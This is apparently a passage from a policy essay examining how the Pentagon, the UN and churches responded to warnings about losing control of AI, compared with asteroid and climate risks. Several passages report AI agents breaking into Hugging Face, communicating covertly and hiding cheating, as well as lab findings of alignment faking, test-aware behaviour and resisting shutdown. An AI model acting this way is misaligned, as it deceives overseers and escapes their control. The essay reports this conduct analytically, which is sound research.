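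The danger the department did see in the episode was that it might lose access to the software. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026), Michael described the moment when defence leaders realised how much they depended on Anthropic. By then, the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to press reports that DefenseScoop cites.

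### Emil Michael and the retired officers

Michael gave the Pentagon's best-known response to the extinction warnings on 10 September 2026, two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Speaking at a defence industry conference in Washington, he said it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He attributed this to fear of data centres and of change, "all the fears that have coalesced in one well-written tweet" (Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026)). He thought the free market could help to deal with any harms.

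This explains why people might be afraid, but it doesn't address whether anyone could control a superintelligent system. It also isn't obvious how the free market would help. The risk of losing customers gives a company a good incentive to fix ordinary faults in its product, but a large enough catastrophe would leave no customers.

Michael's remarks are weak evidence of what the armed forces think. He is a former Uber executive who leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, and he was in a legal fight with the company Coxon had just left. He also agreed with the White House. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the end of the month the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A serving officer who disagreed would have had to contradict her civilian superiors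 in public.

Former service members can speak more freely, and a few have. Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, urged Washington to recognise the threat in the same week that Michael dismissed it. Eli Crane, the congressman who asked in April whether the AI race might end in "our own destruction", is a former Navy SEAL.

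Mullen and Kelly both retired from the Navy in 2011, so fear for their careers can't explain why they took so long. Three politically active veterans aren't a representative sample of military opinion. According to the office of Representative Dave Min, former Pentagon official Mark Beall told the roundtable where Crane asked his question that Congress risked losing the country's competitive edge if it didn't act on national security concerns.

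### No mandate, no belief, or a familiar enemy

The Pentagon paid for the JASON study of general AI eight years before Congress ordered a steering committee, so the lack of a mandate did not stop it from looking at the subject. The best evidence for the mandate explanation is that the 2012 directive dealt only with weapons, and that Congress asked the NSCAI how to advance AI, so a chapter on slowing it down would have been out of place in its report. But the steering committee's instructions now include general AI, and it has shown little public sign of activity, so the lack of a mandate was not the only obstacle.

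The JASON report supports the second reading, that defence officials didn't believe the warnings. It gave technical reasons, came from people with no obvious stake in the answer, and agreed with the White House's conclusion from three months earlier. Michael's speech also shows disbelief, but he gave no comparable reasons, and he spoke after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Most of the documents since 2018 fit a third reading, in which officials treated an unfamiliar danger as a familiar one, an adversary with better weapons. The NSCAI wrote about beating China, and Harrigan's amendment covers loss of control but has far more text on China. Michael, too, took AI seriously when he could picture an attacker using it. C4ISRNET's *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* reports his concern that companies were releasing "cyber weapons", and he named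 Anthropic's Mythos model.

A defence ministry that fully believed in loss of control might also write mostly about China, because dealing with China is its job. Its treatment of its own AI systems should be better evidence of what it believes. Fear of a rival's AI is a reason to adopt new models quickly, whereas fear of losing control is a reason to test them for longer and sometimes not to use them. In his memo, Hegseth prioritised speed for the department's own models, which suggests little fear of losing control of them.

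Loss of control over AI can be described accurately in military terms. Four years after his commission's report, Eric Schmidt joined Hendrycks and colleagues in listing it as a threat to national security, alongside rival states and terrorists. But the remedies they emphasise are mostly directed at people: sabotaging a rival's AI project, tracking advanced chips and keeping models away from terrorists. They also recommend research on keeping AI under control, but that is work for AI developers more than for soldiers.

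Disbelief therefore better explains the Pentagon's record up to 2017, when leading scientists were telling it not to worry. After that, the Pentagon's habit of looking for an enemy explains more. That habit also made the delay harder to end, because each sign that AI was becoming more powerful gave the Pentagon another reason to hurry.

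## The United Nations

The United Nations has no military rival, and hardly any subject lies outside its mandate. Its charter covers peace and security, human rights, and economic and social problems. But it has little power of its own and relies on its 193 member countries to agree to rules, pay for its work and carry out its decisions.

Diplomats had an early chance to hear the argument for catastrophic AI risk in October 2015, when Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark spoke at an event at UN headquarters in New York. Georgia organised the event with the UN's crime research institute. The institute later opened a small centre on AI, but the centre came to work mostly with police forces. Governments apparently did not take up the argument at the UN for nearly eight years.

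### How a subject gets discussed and decided

Getting the Security Council to discuss a subject is easy. Its 15 members take turns as president for a month, and the president plans that month's meetings. AI can be discussed under an existing agenda item. In September 2025 South Korea held a debate on it under the standing item "Maintenance of international peace and security", according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The president can also invite outside experts. The United Nations transcript of that debate shows that the president proposed the speakers and nobody objected. The five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can't veto a meeting, because the veto doesn't apply to questions of procedure.

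Making a decision is harder, and the rules depend on the body.

| Body | What a decision needs | Effect on countries |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto | Can bind every UN member |
| General Assembly | A majority, or two-thirds on important questions | Recommendation |
| Weapons talks in Geneva | Consensus, so one country can block it | A treaty would bind only those that join |
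| UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture | A majority, for a recommendation | Recommendation |
| Scientific panel on AI | Broad agreement among 40 experts | None |

The Security Council could in principle regulate AI. In 2004 it ordered every country to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. If it found that frontier AI threatened international peace, it could order governments to license the developers.

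Regulating AI developers by treaty would need the consent of the United States and China, where nearly all of them are. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the General Assembly created in 2025, reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. A treaty that every other country signed would cover the makers of only 12% of these models, although its members could set conditions for selling foreign models in their own markets, as the European Union does.

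### Weapons and ethics, 2014 to 2021

The UN's longest-running discussion of AI is about weapons. In 2014 the members of a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers began meeting in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. By 2019 they had agreed on 11 principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. They never agreed on a binding rule. The talks work by consensus, and several countries with advanced armed forces, including Russia and the United States, did not want a new treaty.

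When the General Assembly voted in December 2024, 166 countries supported further talks in New York on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In Geneva, Russia could have blocked a decision by itself. But the Assembly can't force countries to accept a treaty. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging them to start negotiating one.

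The Geneva talks were mostly about whether a machine should decide to kill, so they barely addressed the core argument about superintelligence. They do show that governments can raise a technology at the UN before it is mature, because very few weapons in 2014 could choose their targets without human help.

UNESCO's members, which did not then include the United States, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Under the recommendation, people may hand control to AI in limited cases but should not leave life-and-death decisions to it. UNESCO was thinking of control as something people choose to give up, whereas in the core argument they lose it without choosing to.

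### When loss of control first came up

Guterres had been warning about AI since about 2017, but *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate* (Moyo, 2026) describes those early warnings as being about jobs, global security and the disruption of societies. In June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, he repeated the scientists' warning of an existential threat and said the world should take it seriously.

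Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI that July, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the meeting that countries must prevent "risks beyond human control" and that people must always be able to press a pause button. This seems to be the first time a government raised loss of control in the Council. Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher, warned the same meeting of human extinction and said that nobody had given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people.

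The Council met on AI again in December 2024, at the request of the United States, and in September 2025. At the 2025 meeting Yoshua Bengio named "the loss of human control" first among the risks, ahead of malicious use and the concentration of power, according to the United Nations record. Members agreed that AI could be dangerous, but CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* describes a split between those who wanted central rules and those who preferred to leave the rules to each country.

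### How the scientific panel came about

In October 2023 Guterres appointed an advisory body of experts from governments, companies and universities. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and regular talks among governments. The advisers also considered an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but like the White House in 2016, they preferred to study the danger first, and thought countries might need an agency only if the risks became more serious.

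In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, governments promised to create the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. After negotiations (Onmanorama, 2026), the General Assembly set up both without a vote in August 2025.

To get everyone to agree, the resolution had to limit both bodies to "the non-military domain". The Geneva talks cover only weapons, so neither the two bodies nor the talks have a clear mandate to examine an army's use of a general-purpose model to plan operations or sort intelligence.

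The United States had let the resolution pass, but in February 2026 it voted against appointing the panel's 40 members, and its delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The General Assembly approved the members 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. No country has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not block the appointments.

### What the panel found

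The panel's preliminary report, published in July 2026, found that the risk of losing control grows as people give AI agents more freedom to act alone, and that existing checks are not good enough. An AI may pretend during training to share its developers' goals, follow a hidden plan, or notice that it is in a test and behave better. In laboratory experiments, AI systems had already broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down, as the core argument predicts.

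The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act, but may be too late by the time they have it. This is a good argument against waiting for proof, but it doesn't help a minister choose what to do in the meantime. The panel's mandate discourages it from giving that advice, because its work must be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

Loss of control takes up only a small part of the report, which also covers schools, farming, languages and the safety of children. The panel's two co-chairs were more direct in a press release from the United Nations (2026). Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, said that the risks to "our species" were too high.

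On 21 September the panel followed the report with a brief on the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Bengio said that researchers had long expected loss of control to require a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. All three had now come together outside a laboratory. According to Global Issues, the agents coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for communication and hid their attempts to cheat.

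The panel partly blamed neglected cybersecurity, which companies know how to fix. It was more worried about training methods, which can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, summed up the brief as a warning of a "slight but real" potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. This warning is far more cautious than Jacob Coxon's prediction two weeks earlier, but the panel includes scientists from the United States, China and Russia.

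Those scientists serve as individuals, so their agreement doesn't commit any government. The panel can therefore describe a risk that no UN body can regulate. The panel's findings go to the Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Governments can discuss the findings there, but neither the Dialogue nor the General Assembly can make binding rules.

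### September 2026

On 16 September Guterres spent nearly half of a press briefing on AI. UN News' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026) reported that he named "three existential threats": runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. "Runaway" may have been the reporter's word. Inequality is unlikely to wipe out humanity, so Guterres was probably using "existential" more loosely than Bostrom does. He also said that voluntary pauses would fail if only a few countries took part.

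*UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (Slodkowski, 2026) reports that Guterres wanted leaders to listen to "those on the front lines of the development of AI". He was therefore relying on the same insiders who had just alarmed Congress. He repeated his call for oversight to the General Assembly on 22 September, and within the hour President Donald Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump compared the people who warned about AI to those who had warned about global warming.

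The next day France, which held the presidency, convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio spoke alongside the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. "The companies building the most powerful AI systems admit their products pose catastrophic risks," he said, adding that they had no convincing technical solutions. Stanciuc reports that Bengio called for governments to license frontier AI.

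The company heads also wanted rules. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe, and that the biggest decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Countries would also need ways to check that others kept their promises.

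Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company hit by the July attack, was less worried about powerful AI itself than about only a few companies or countries having it. He wanted more open-source AI and warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions. Still, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) shows that all four speakers wanted better cross-border reporting of AI incidents. Delangue would even require companies to share complete records of what their agents did.

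None of the four had a vote, and the governments that did were further apart. 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's state news agency, give the main positions:

- Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to press the pause button.
- Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called for international cooperation that gave equal weight to development and safety.
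- Russia's representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but wanted each country to decide how.
- The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted common rules and a global system for governing AI.

Fu also warned against "digital hegemony" and said that companies should accept public oversight, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). This sounds much closer to what Bengio wanted than the American position does. But China gives up little by supporting global rules while the United States is sure to refuse them, so the speech is weak evidence that China would let foreign inspectors into its laboratories.

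### A framework within a year

On 23 November Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that, under the framework, countries would agree on minimum standards for frontier AI, common ways to test for risks, and the safeguards those risks require. He compared AI to aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, which earned public trust because governments held their makers to account.

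A Secretary-General can propose such a framework but can't adopt it. Guterres will also not be in office to press for this one after his term ends on 31 December 2026.

### Lack of mandate or lack of agreement

Little in the UN's record suggests that it lacked a mandate. The Security Council has held formal meetings on AI every year since 2023, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* records an informal one on 2 September 2026. Later that month, Liberia's ambassador told the Council that any technology affecting war and stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". Some UN bodies do have narrow mandates, such as those that exclude military AI, but their own members imposed these limits.

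The United States had not always argued that the UN's work on AI exceeded its mandate. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, it sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and that December it convened the Security Council's second meeting on the subject. The American government changed between then and 2026, with no change to the UN's charter.

Lack of agreement explains the UN's slow response since 2023 much better. Governments accepted a panel, a dialogue and several recommendations, but none of these required them to restrain any company. On the five-level scale, the UN reached the level of a standing body but not that of a binding rule.

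Neither explanation works for the years before 2023. A government can raise a subject without anyone's consent, and the weapons talks began without agreement on their intended outcome. Any country could have asked for a similar discussion of superintelligence after Bostrom and Tegmark spoke in 2015. Apparently none did, most likely because no government was worried enough.

Countries also withhold consent for different reasons. Trump told the Assembly that he did not believe the warnings, whereas Russia accepted the need for control but objected to others deciding how to achieve it. Better evidence might change an American president's mind, but it would not answer Russia's objection. A shared system for reporting AI incidents would be a fairly easy way to find out how deep the disagreement goes, because it would not require anyone to slow down. If the United States refused even that, it would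 be objecting to the UN's involvement, not just to limits on AI.

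## The churches

The Catholic Church can take a position without the agreement of 193 governments. Popes have written about war, wages, medicine and the climate, so it would have been hard to argue that AI lay outside their mandate. Stephen Hawking belonged to the Vatican's Pontifical Academy of Sciences from 1986 until his death in 2018. When he warned in 2014 that AI could end the human race, Church officials could have asked him to explain.

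### From the 2016 workshop to the Rome Call

Neuroscientists and AI researchers met at the academy in late 2016 for a workshop on the "power and limits" of AI, within two months of the White House report that set fears of extinction aside. The Vatican therefore began studying AI about as early as Washington did, though a workshop of scientists does not commit the Church to anything. Church leaders also began talking to executives from Google, LinkedIn and other Silicon Valley firms. These "Minerva Dialogues" went back nearly a decade by 2026, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) article *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*.

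In February 2020 the Pontifical Academy for Life, which works mainly on bioethics, signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian minister. The signatories promised to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Reliability is somewhat relevant to loss of control, but none of the six is about a system that resists correction.

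The six principles Microsoft published in 2018 match the Vatican's almost item for item, with "accountability" in place of "responsibility" and "fairness" in place of "impartiality". Many organisations were writing similar lists at the time, so the Vatican didn't necessarily copy Microsoft's. Still, it seems to have taken its idea of AI ethics from the people it was already talking to, few of whom were discussing extinction.

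### Loss of control in *Antiqua et nova*

In January 2025 two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. Most of its 117 paragraphs are about human nature, work, health care, schools, deepfakes, privacy and war. A few come close to the warnings about catastrophic AI risk.

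| Paragraph | Content | Kind of danger |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Some researchers hope for general AI or superintelligence; others fear it could "eclipse the human person" | Unspecified |
| 45 | People may become less able to control AI as it learns more independently | Loss of control |
| 101 | Some AI researchers see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity | Autonomous weapons |
| 102 | The "more immediate and pressing concern" is people with malicious intentions | Misuse |
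| 104–105 | People are handing control of the world's resources to machines, and may treat AI as a god | Control that people give up |

In paragraph 101 of its note on AI, the Vatican reasoned that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of mass destruction. It presented this as the reason some AI researchers fear for humanity's survival, but that isn't their main argument. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence built to do mathematics turns the solar system into a calculating device, though it starts with no weapons. A bishop who knew the subject only from the Vatican's note could reasonably conclude that banning autonomous weapons would remove most of the existential risk.

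The Vatican came closer to the core argument in paragraph 45, where it accepted that people's control over AI "may effectively diminish" and asked how to ensure that AI works for people and not against them. But the same paragraph claims that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them". This is an engineering claim that doesn't follow from any doctrine, and it is doubtful. The UN's scientific panel warned in 2026 that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Assigning a goal doesn't guarantee safety either, as the agent that went round in circles collecting points showed.

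The Holy See discussed AI escaping human control in only one paragraph, which was about responsibility. It first mentioned extinction 56 paragraphs later, in a passage on war, and never connected the two.

### The encyclical and the call for a slowdown

Leo XIV, who became pope in May 2025, raised AI publicly on his third day in office, according to The Express Tribune's *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026). He made AI the subject of his first encyclical, a letter that ranks among the most authoritative kinds of papal teaching. He published the encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* ("Magnificent Humanity"), on 25 May 2026, about seven weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

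News reports of the encyclical mostly describe harms that people cause with AI. Leo warned that AI systems spread misinformation and favour conflict, and he asked for international regulation. The News International's *Pope Leo warns of AI apocalypse, urges strict global ethics oversight* (2026) also reports his warnings that AI makes war easier to start and that automation could leave people in "forced inactivity". He wanted to "disarm" AI, meaning both to end a few companies' control over it and to keep it under human oversight.

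Leo came closest to discussing loss of control when he explained how he had reached this view, though he was again talking about weapons. At the launch, he said that "very troubling voices" in the industry had warned him about autonomous weapons that nobody could effectively govern, according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed*.

The encyclical also called for a slowdown, according to Winfield's Associated Press story *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*. That was more than three months before Dario Amodei made a similar request. In *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'*, published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, Wysocki (2026) pointed out that Leo had been talking about a pause long before the alarm of September, though "slowdown" is probably the better word for what he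 asked for in May. His reasons also seem to have differed from Amodei's. Amodei was worried about AI that helps build its successors, while the reported themes of the encyclical are war, work, truth and the power of a few companies.

The day after he signed the encyclical, Leo also set up a standing commission on AI that brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), a commentary published the day the encyclical came out. He later said that its first purpose was to coordinate the use of AI inside Vatican City and examine the technology's risks and benefits. The Church therefore reaches the third of the five levels of response for AI in general, but only partly reaches it for catastrophic risk. Vatican City has had binding rules on AI since January 2025, which ban discriminatory and manipulative uses.

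### Leo's speeches of September 2026

In September Leo touched on AI in two prepared speeches within two days. On the 24th he told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that AI had brought "new dangers to security and international peace" and urged leaders to "govern wisely". The News International used the word "apocalypse" in its headline but does not quote him saying it. El Pregonero's *Papa León XIV* (2026) records that he also warned about using AI to monitor, manipulate and discriminate against people.

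The next day, at UNESCO in Paris, Pope Leo said that AI can correlate data but can't answer what life means, according to *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026). *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity 'discarded'* (Arocho Esteves, 2026) describes his main complaint, that people set human dignity aside for efficiency and productivity.

Leo was much more direct on the flight home on 28 September, when a journalist asked what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophic risks. President Trump had called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo replied that the experts' concerns were not "fake news", and that "we can't just sit back and pretend nothing is going to happen". He said he wasn't panicking and that he slept at night. The Dialog's *Pope Leo says AI concerns are real* (2026) quotes him as saying that the Vatican was looking for ways to keep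 AI from reaching a point "where it could destroy humanity".

With this answer, Leo clearly acknowledged existential risk and contradicted the American president. But he was responding to a journalist's question, whereas the reported passages of his prepared speeches were about how people use AI and how it affects their dignity. An unscripted answer also carries far less authority in the Church than an encyclical.

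On 30 October Pope Leo told AI experts at the Vatican that the "most urgent" task was to identify international institutions that could put ethical principles into practice, according to Newsday's *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026). The United Nations had been unable to provide such an institution.

### Why the Church calls AI a tool

Catholics believe God made people in his image, as a unity of body and soul. In *Antiqua et nova*, the Holy See treats intelligence as belonging to the whole person and developing through living, feeling and loving. On this view, a computer can calculate but can't understand, choose freely or listen to a conscience. AI is therefore "a tool, not a person", and only people can be responsible for what it does.

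The Vatican's principle usefully stops a company from blaming its software. Under it, OpenAI would be answerable for its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, however surprised its engineers were. The note quotes the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

It would be a mistake to assume that the danger must also come from the makers and users, because a system can be dangerous without understanding anything. The Morris worm did its damage without any understanding of the internet, and a chess program can beat any human player without knowing that it is playing a game. Deciding who is to blame for a runaway system also does not tell anyone how to stop it.

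The Vatican's account of AI is compatible with this reply. It describes machine intelligence as "functional", meaning that people judge it by its results and not by how it gets them. A footnote adds that even a future general AI that seemed truly intelligent would still be functional. Functional intelligence is enough for the core argument, which does not depend on a system having an inner life.

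A Catholic could accept all this and still hold the doctrine that AI is a tool. If makers are responsible for what they build, it may be a grave wrong to build something they can't control, even with the best intentions. That would be a stricter standard than most governments apply. So the doctrine helps explain why the Church wrote so much about users and so little about runaway systems, but it didn't require this emphasis.

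### Other religious bodies

American evangelicals reasoned in much the same way. In April 2019 the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, published a 12-article statement of principles. It denied that AI could have moral agency or that people could delegate moral blame to it in war. It also predicted that AI would far surpass many human abilities, which was bolder than anything in the 2016 White House report. But it told Christians not to fear the future, because God controls it.

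That belief could make extinction by machine seem impossible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many Christians who share it have campaigned against nuclear weapons. In June 2023, two weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Southern Baptists passed a resolution on AI at their annual meeting. They asked Christians to help shape the technology before it affected their communities, and warned that AI could be dangerous and dehumanising if people didn't use it wisely.

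Two other evangelical leaders, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, went further in a letter to Trump in May 2025. They supported AI tools that cure diseases, but opposed autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. They too believe that God made only people in his image, so holding this belief doesn't have to prevent people from recognising the core argument.

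The World Council of Churches, which brings together more than 350 mostly Protestant and Orthodox churches, adopted a statement on the unregulated development of AI in June 2023. The Church of England was involved earlier through the bishops who sit in the House of Lords. Steven Croft, then Bishop of Oxford, served on the committee that produced the Lords' 2018 report on AI. In April 2024 the Archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed the Rome Call.

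Representatives of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, a Muslim organisation, signed the Rome Call at the Vatican in January 2023. Buddhist, Hindu and other religious leaders followed in Hiroshima in July 2024. Buddhism teaches neither a creator God nor a permanent soul, so the Call's six principles don't depend on the Catholic view of the person. However, the signatures are weak evidence of what these traditions would have concluded on their own, because the signatories endorsed a text that the Vatican and two technology companies had already agreed.

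### Concepts, advisers or incentives

Churches began responding to AI risk at about the same time as governments and were slower to discuss loss of control. *Antiqua et nova* came out 18 months after governments had raised the subject in the UN Security Council. If elections, lobbying or military rivalry had caused most of the delay, churches should have responded well before governments. Neither a narrow mandate nor fear of what machine-learning researchers might think can explain why churches were slow.

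Churches have their own incentives. A bishop may not want to sound like a street preacher announcing the end of the world, though there is no good evidence that this kept anyone quiet. The Catholic Church also likes to be seen as a leader, but that would have encouraged it to speak sooner. *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* calls the Church the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the AI era, although UNESCO had done so in 2021.

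The Church's existing concepts may explain its emphasis on work and weapons. Leo chose his name partly in memory of Leo XIII, who wrote about the rights of workers during the Industrial Revolution. The Church has taught about labour since 1891 and about just war for much longer, so it could apply established teaching to AI that takes jobs or kills soldiers. It had no such teaching about an artefact that resists its makers, and it looked for a person who was doing wrong, much as the Pentagon looked for an enemy.

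Advisers probably explain more of the timing. While the Vatican was working with Microsoft and IBM, it produced principles about fairness and privacy. By 2026 it was listening to people with different worries. Paolo Benanti, a priest and a leading Vatican adviser on AI, had signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of the encyclical, and in the *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026) Leo accepted his invitation "to walk together". Leo credited conversations with industry leaders for his conviction that AI needed disarming. He called for a slowdown before the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation, so neither can have prompted him.

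Hawking is the main difficulty for this view. He was eminent and a member of the Pope's own academy, but his warning had little visible effect on Church teaching. AI was also much weaker in 2014, and better evidence may have persuaded the advisers before they persuaded the Pope. Not all of these advisers were independent. The Church didn't need AI companies' money, but it relied on some of their executives for advice about which risks to worry about.

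## Was the response slow compared with other catastrophic risks?

Twenty-five years passed between Bill Joy's article and the first binding rules on losing control of AI. Governments take a long time over most things, so that figure means little without comparisons. Asteroid impacts, climate change and gene splicing (moving genes from one species into another) are useful ones because in each case scientists warned of a disaster that nobody alive had experienced, and officials eventually responded.

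### Four risks on the same scale

The table shows when each risk first reached each level of response, with the number of years since the warning in brackets.

| Risk | First serious warning | Official inquiry | Standing body | Dedicated money | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | 1941 | 1981 (40) | 1998 (57) | 1993 (52) | 2005 (64) |
| Climate change | 1957 | 1965 (8) | 1988 (31) | 1978 (21) | 1990 (33) |
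| Gene splicing | 1971 | 1974 (3) | 1974 (3) | by 1978 (7) | 1976 (5) |
| AI | 2000 | 2016 (16) | 2023 (23) | 2023 (23) | 2025 (25) |

A warning counts as serious here if someone with relevant technical knowledge explained what could go wrong. The other dates mark the earliest steps by any government or international body to address the risk itself. For AI, these are the 2016 White House report, Britain's £100 million taskforce, and the European Union's duties for developers. The 2009 panel of AI researchers doesn't count as official because no government asked for it.

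The lags for AI depend heavily on the starting year. Counting from 2014, when Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell spoke out, the standing body took nine years and the binding rule took 11. Counting from 2023, the body and the money came the same year and the rule two years later, while the inquiry had come seven years earlier, in 2016. But I. J. Good wrote in a 1965 paper that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Counting from then, the binding rule took 60 years, almost as long as for asteroids.

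If the response to AI is timed from when eminent specialists took up the warning, the other responses should be too. For asteroids that was 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues argued that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. For climate change it was 1979, when a US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. For gene splicing it was 1974. Counting from these dates, the binding rules took 25 years for asteroids, 11 for climate change, two for gene splicing and 11 for AI. By either method, the response to AI was about as fast as the response to climate change or faster, and much faster than the response to asteroids.

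### Asteroids

Chapman's *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) traces the subject back to 1941, when the Harvard astronomer Fletcher Watson wrote about the danger of an asteroid a few miles wide hitting the Earth. NASA held its first workshop on the danger 40 years later. The participants drafted a 90-page report that never came out. Chapman, who was one of them, later asked the others why, and concluded that the chairman, Gene Shoemaker, had simply been too busy to finish it.

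Ridicule was a problem too, and Chapman writes of a "giggle factor". A 1988 conference on mass extinctions at first rejected a paper by Chapman and David Morrison about the present-day danger of asteroid impacts, then let them put up a poster. Humorists mocked Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern. When nuclear weapons scientists proposed using bombs to deflect asteroids, the press suspected them of trying to save their missile-defence programme.

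Astronomers used craters on the Moon and telescope surveys to estimate that an asteroid or comet more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years, a chance of one in 1,000 per century. In 1990 a House committee told NASA to plan a search. NASA's plan, *The Spaceguard Survey*, proposed a search that would cut the time needed for a nearly complete count of large asteroids from several centuries to about 25 years. Chapman puts the cost at $50 million for six telescopes and $10 million a year to run them. NASA instead offered $1.5 million for search programmes, and by 1993 that had shrunk to less than $500,000.

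In July 1994 pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left black marks as large as the Earth. Congress asked for a new plan before the last ones had landed, but the plan took about a year, public interest faded, and NASA advised against funding it. Congress became interested again in March 1998, after astronomers mistakenly announced that a mile-wide asteroid might hit the Earth in 2028, an error they corrected the next day. In May the first of that summer's two big films about impacts opened, and House members criticised NASA at a hearing. In July NASA announced an office for impact risks, which the false alarm had helped to bring about.

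After that, progress was quick. The search was more than halfway done by 2002, according to congressional testimony published by SpaceRef (2002). Landis, Johnson and Fast report in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that by the end of 2010 NASA had met its goal of finding 90% of the asteroids at least a kilometre wide. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but NASA was still working on this in 2023. That law is the binding rule in the table, although it binds only NASA.

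### Climate change

In 1957 the scientists Roger Revelle and Hans Suess wrote that people were carrying out a large-scale geophysical experiment by burning fossil fuels. Their warning was mild, but President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers discussed the danger in a 1965 report. Congress set up a national climate programme in 1978, and governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988.

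Finland introduced the first carbon tax in 1990. The 1992 climate treaty committed nearly every country to the goal of preventing dangerous warming but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol set such limits for rich countries, but it took effect only in 2005 and without the United States. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990.

A table showing when first steps were taken therefore makes climate policy look better than it is, and may do the same for AI policy, because a first binding rule can be far too weak. Chatonsky, who wants AI institutions modelled on the climate ones, accepts that governments have not done enough about the climate.

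### Gene splicing

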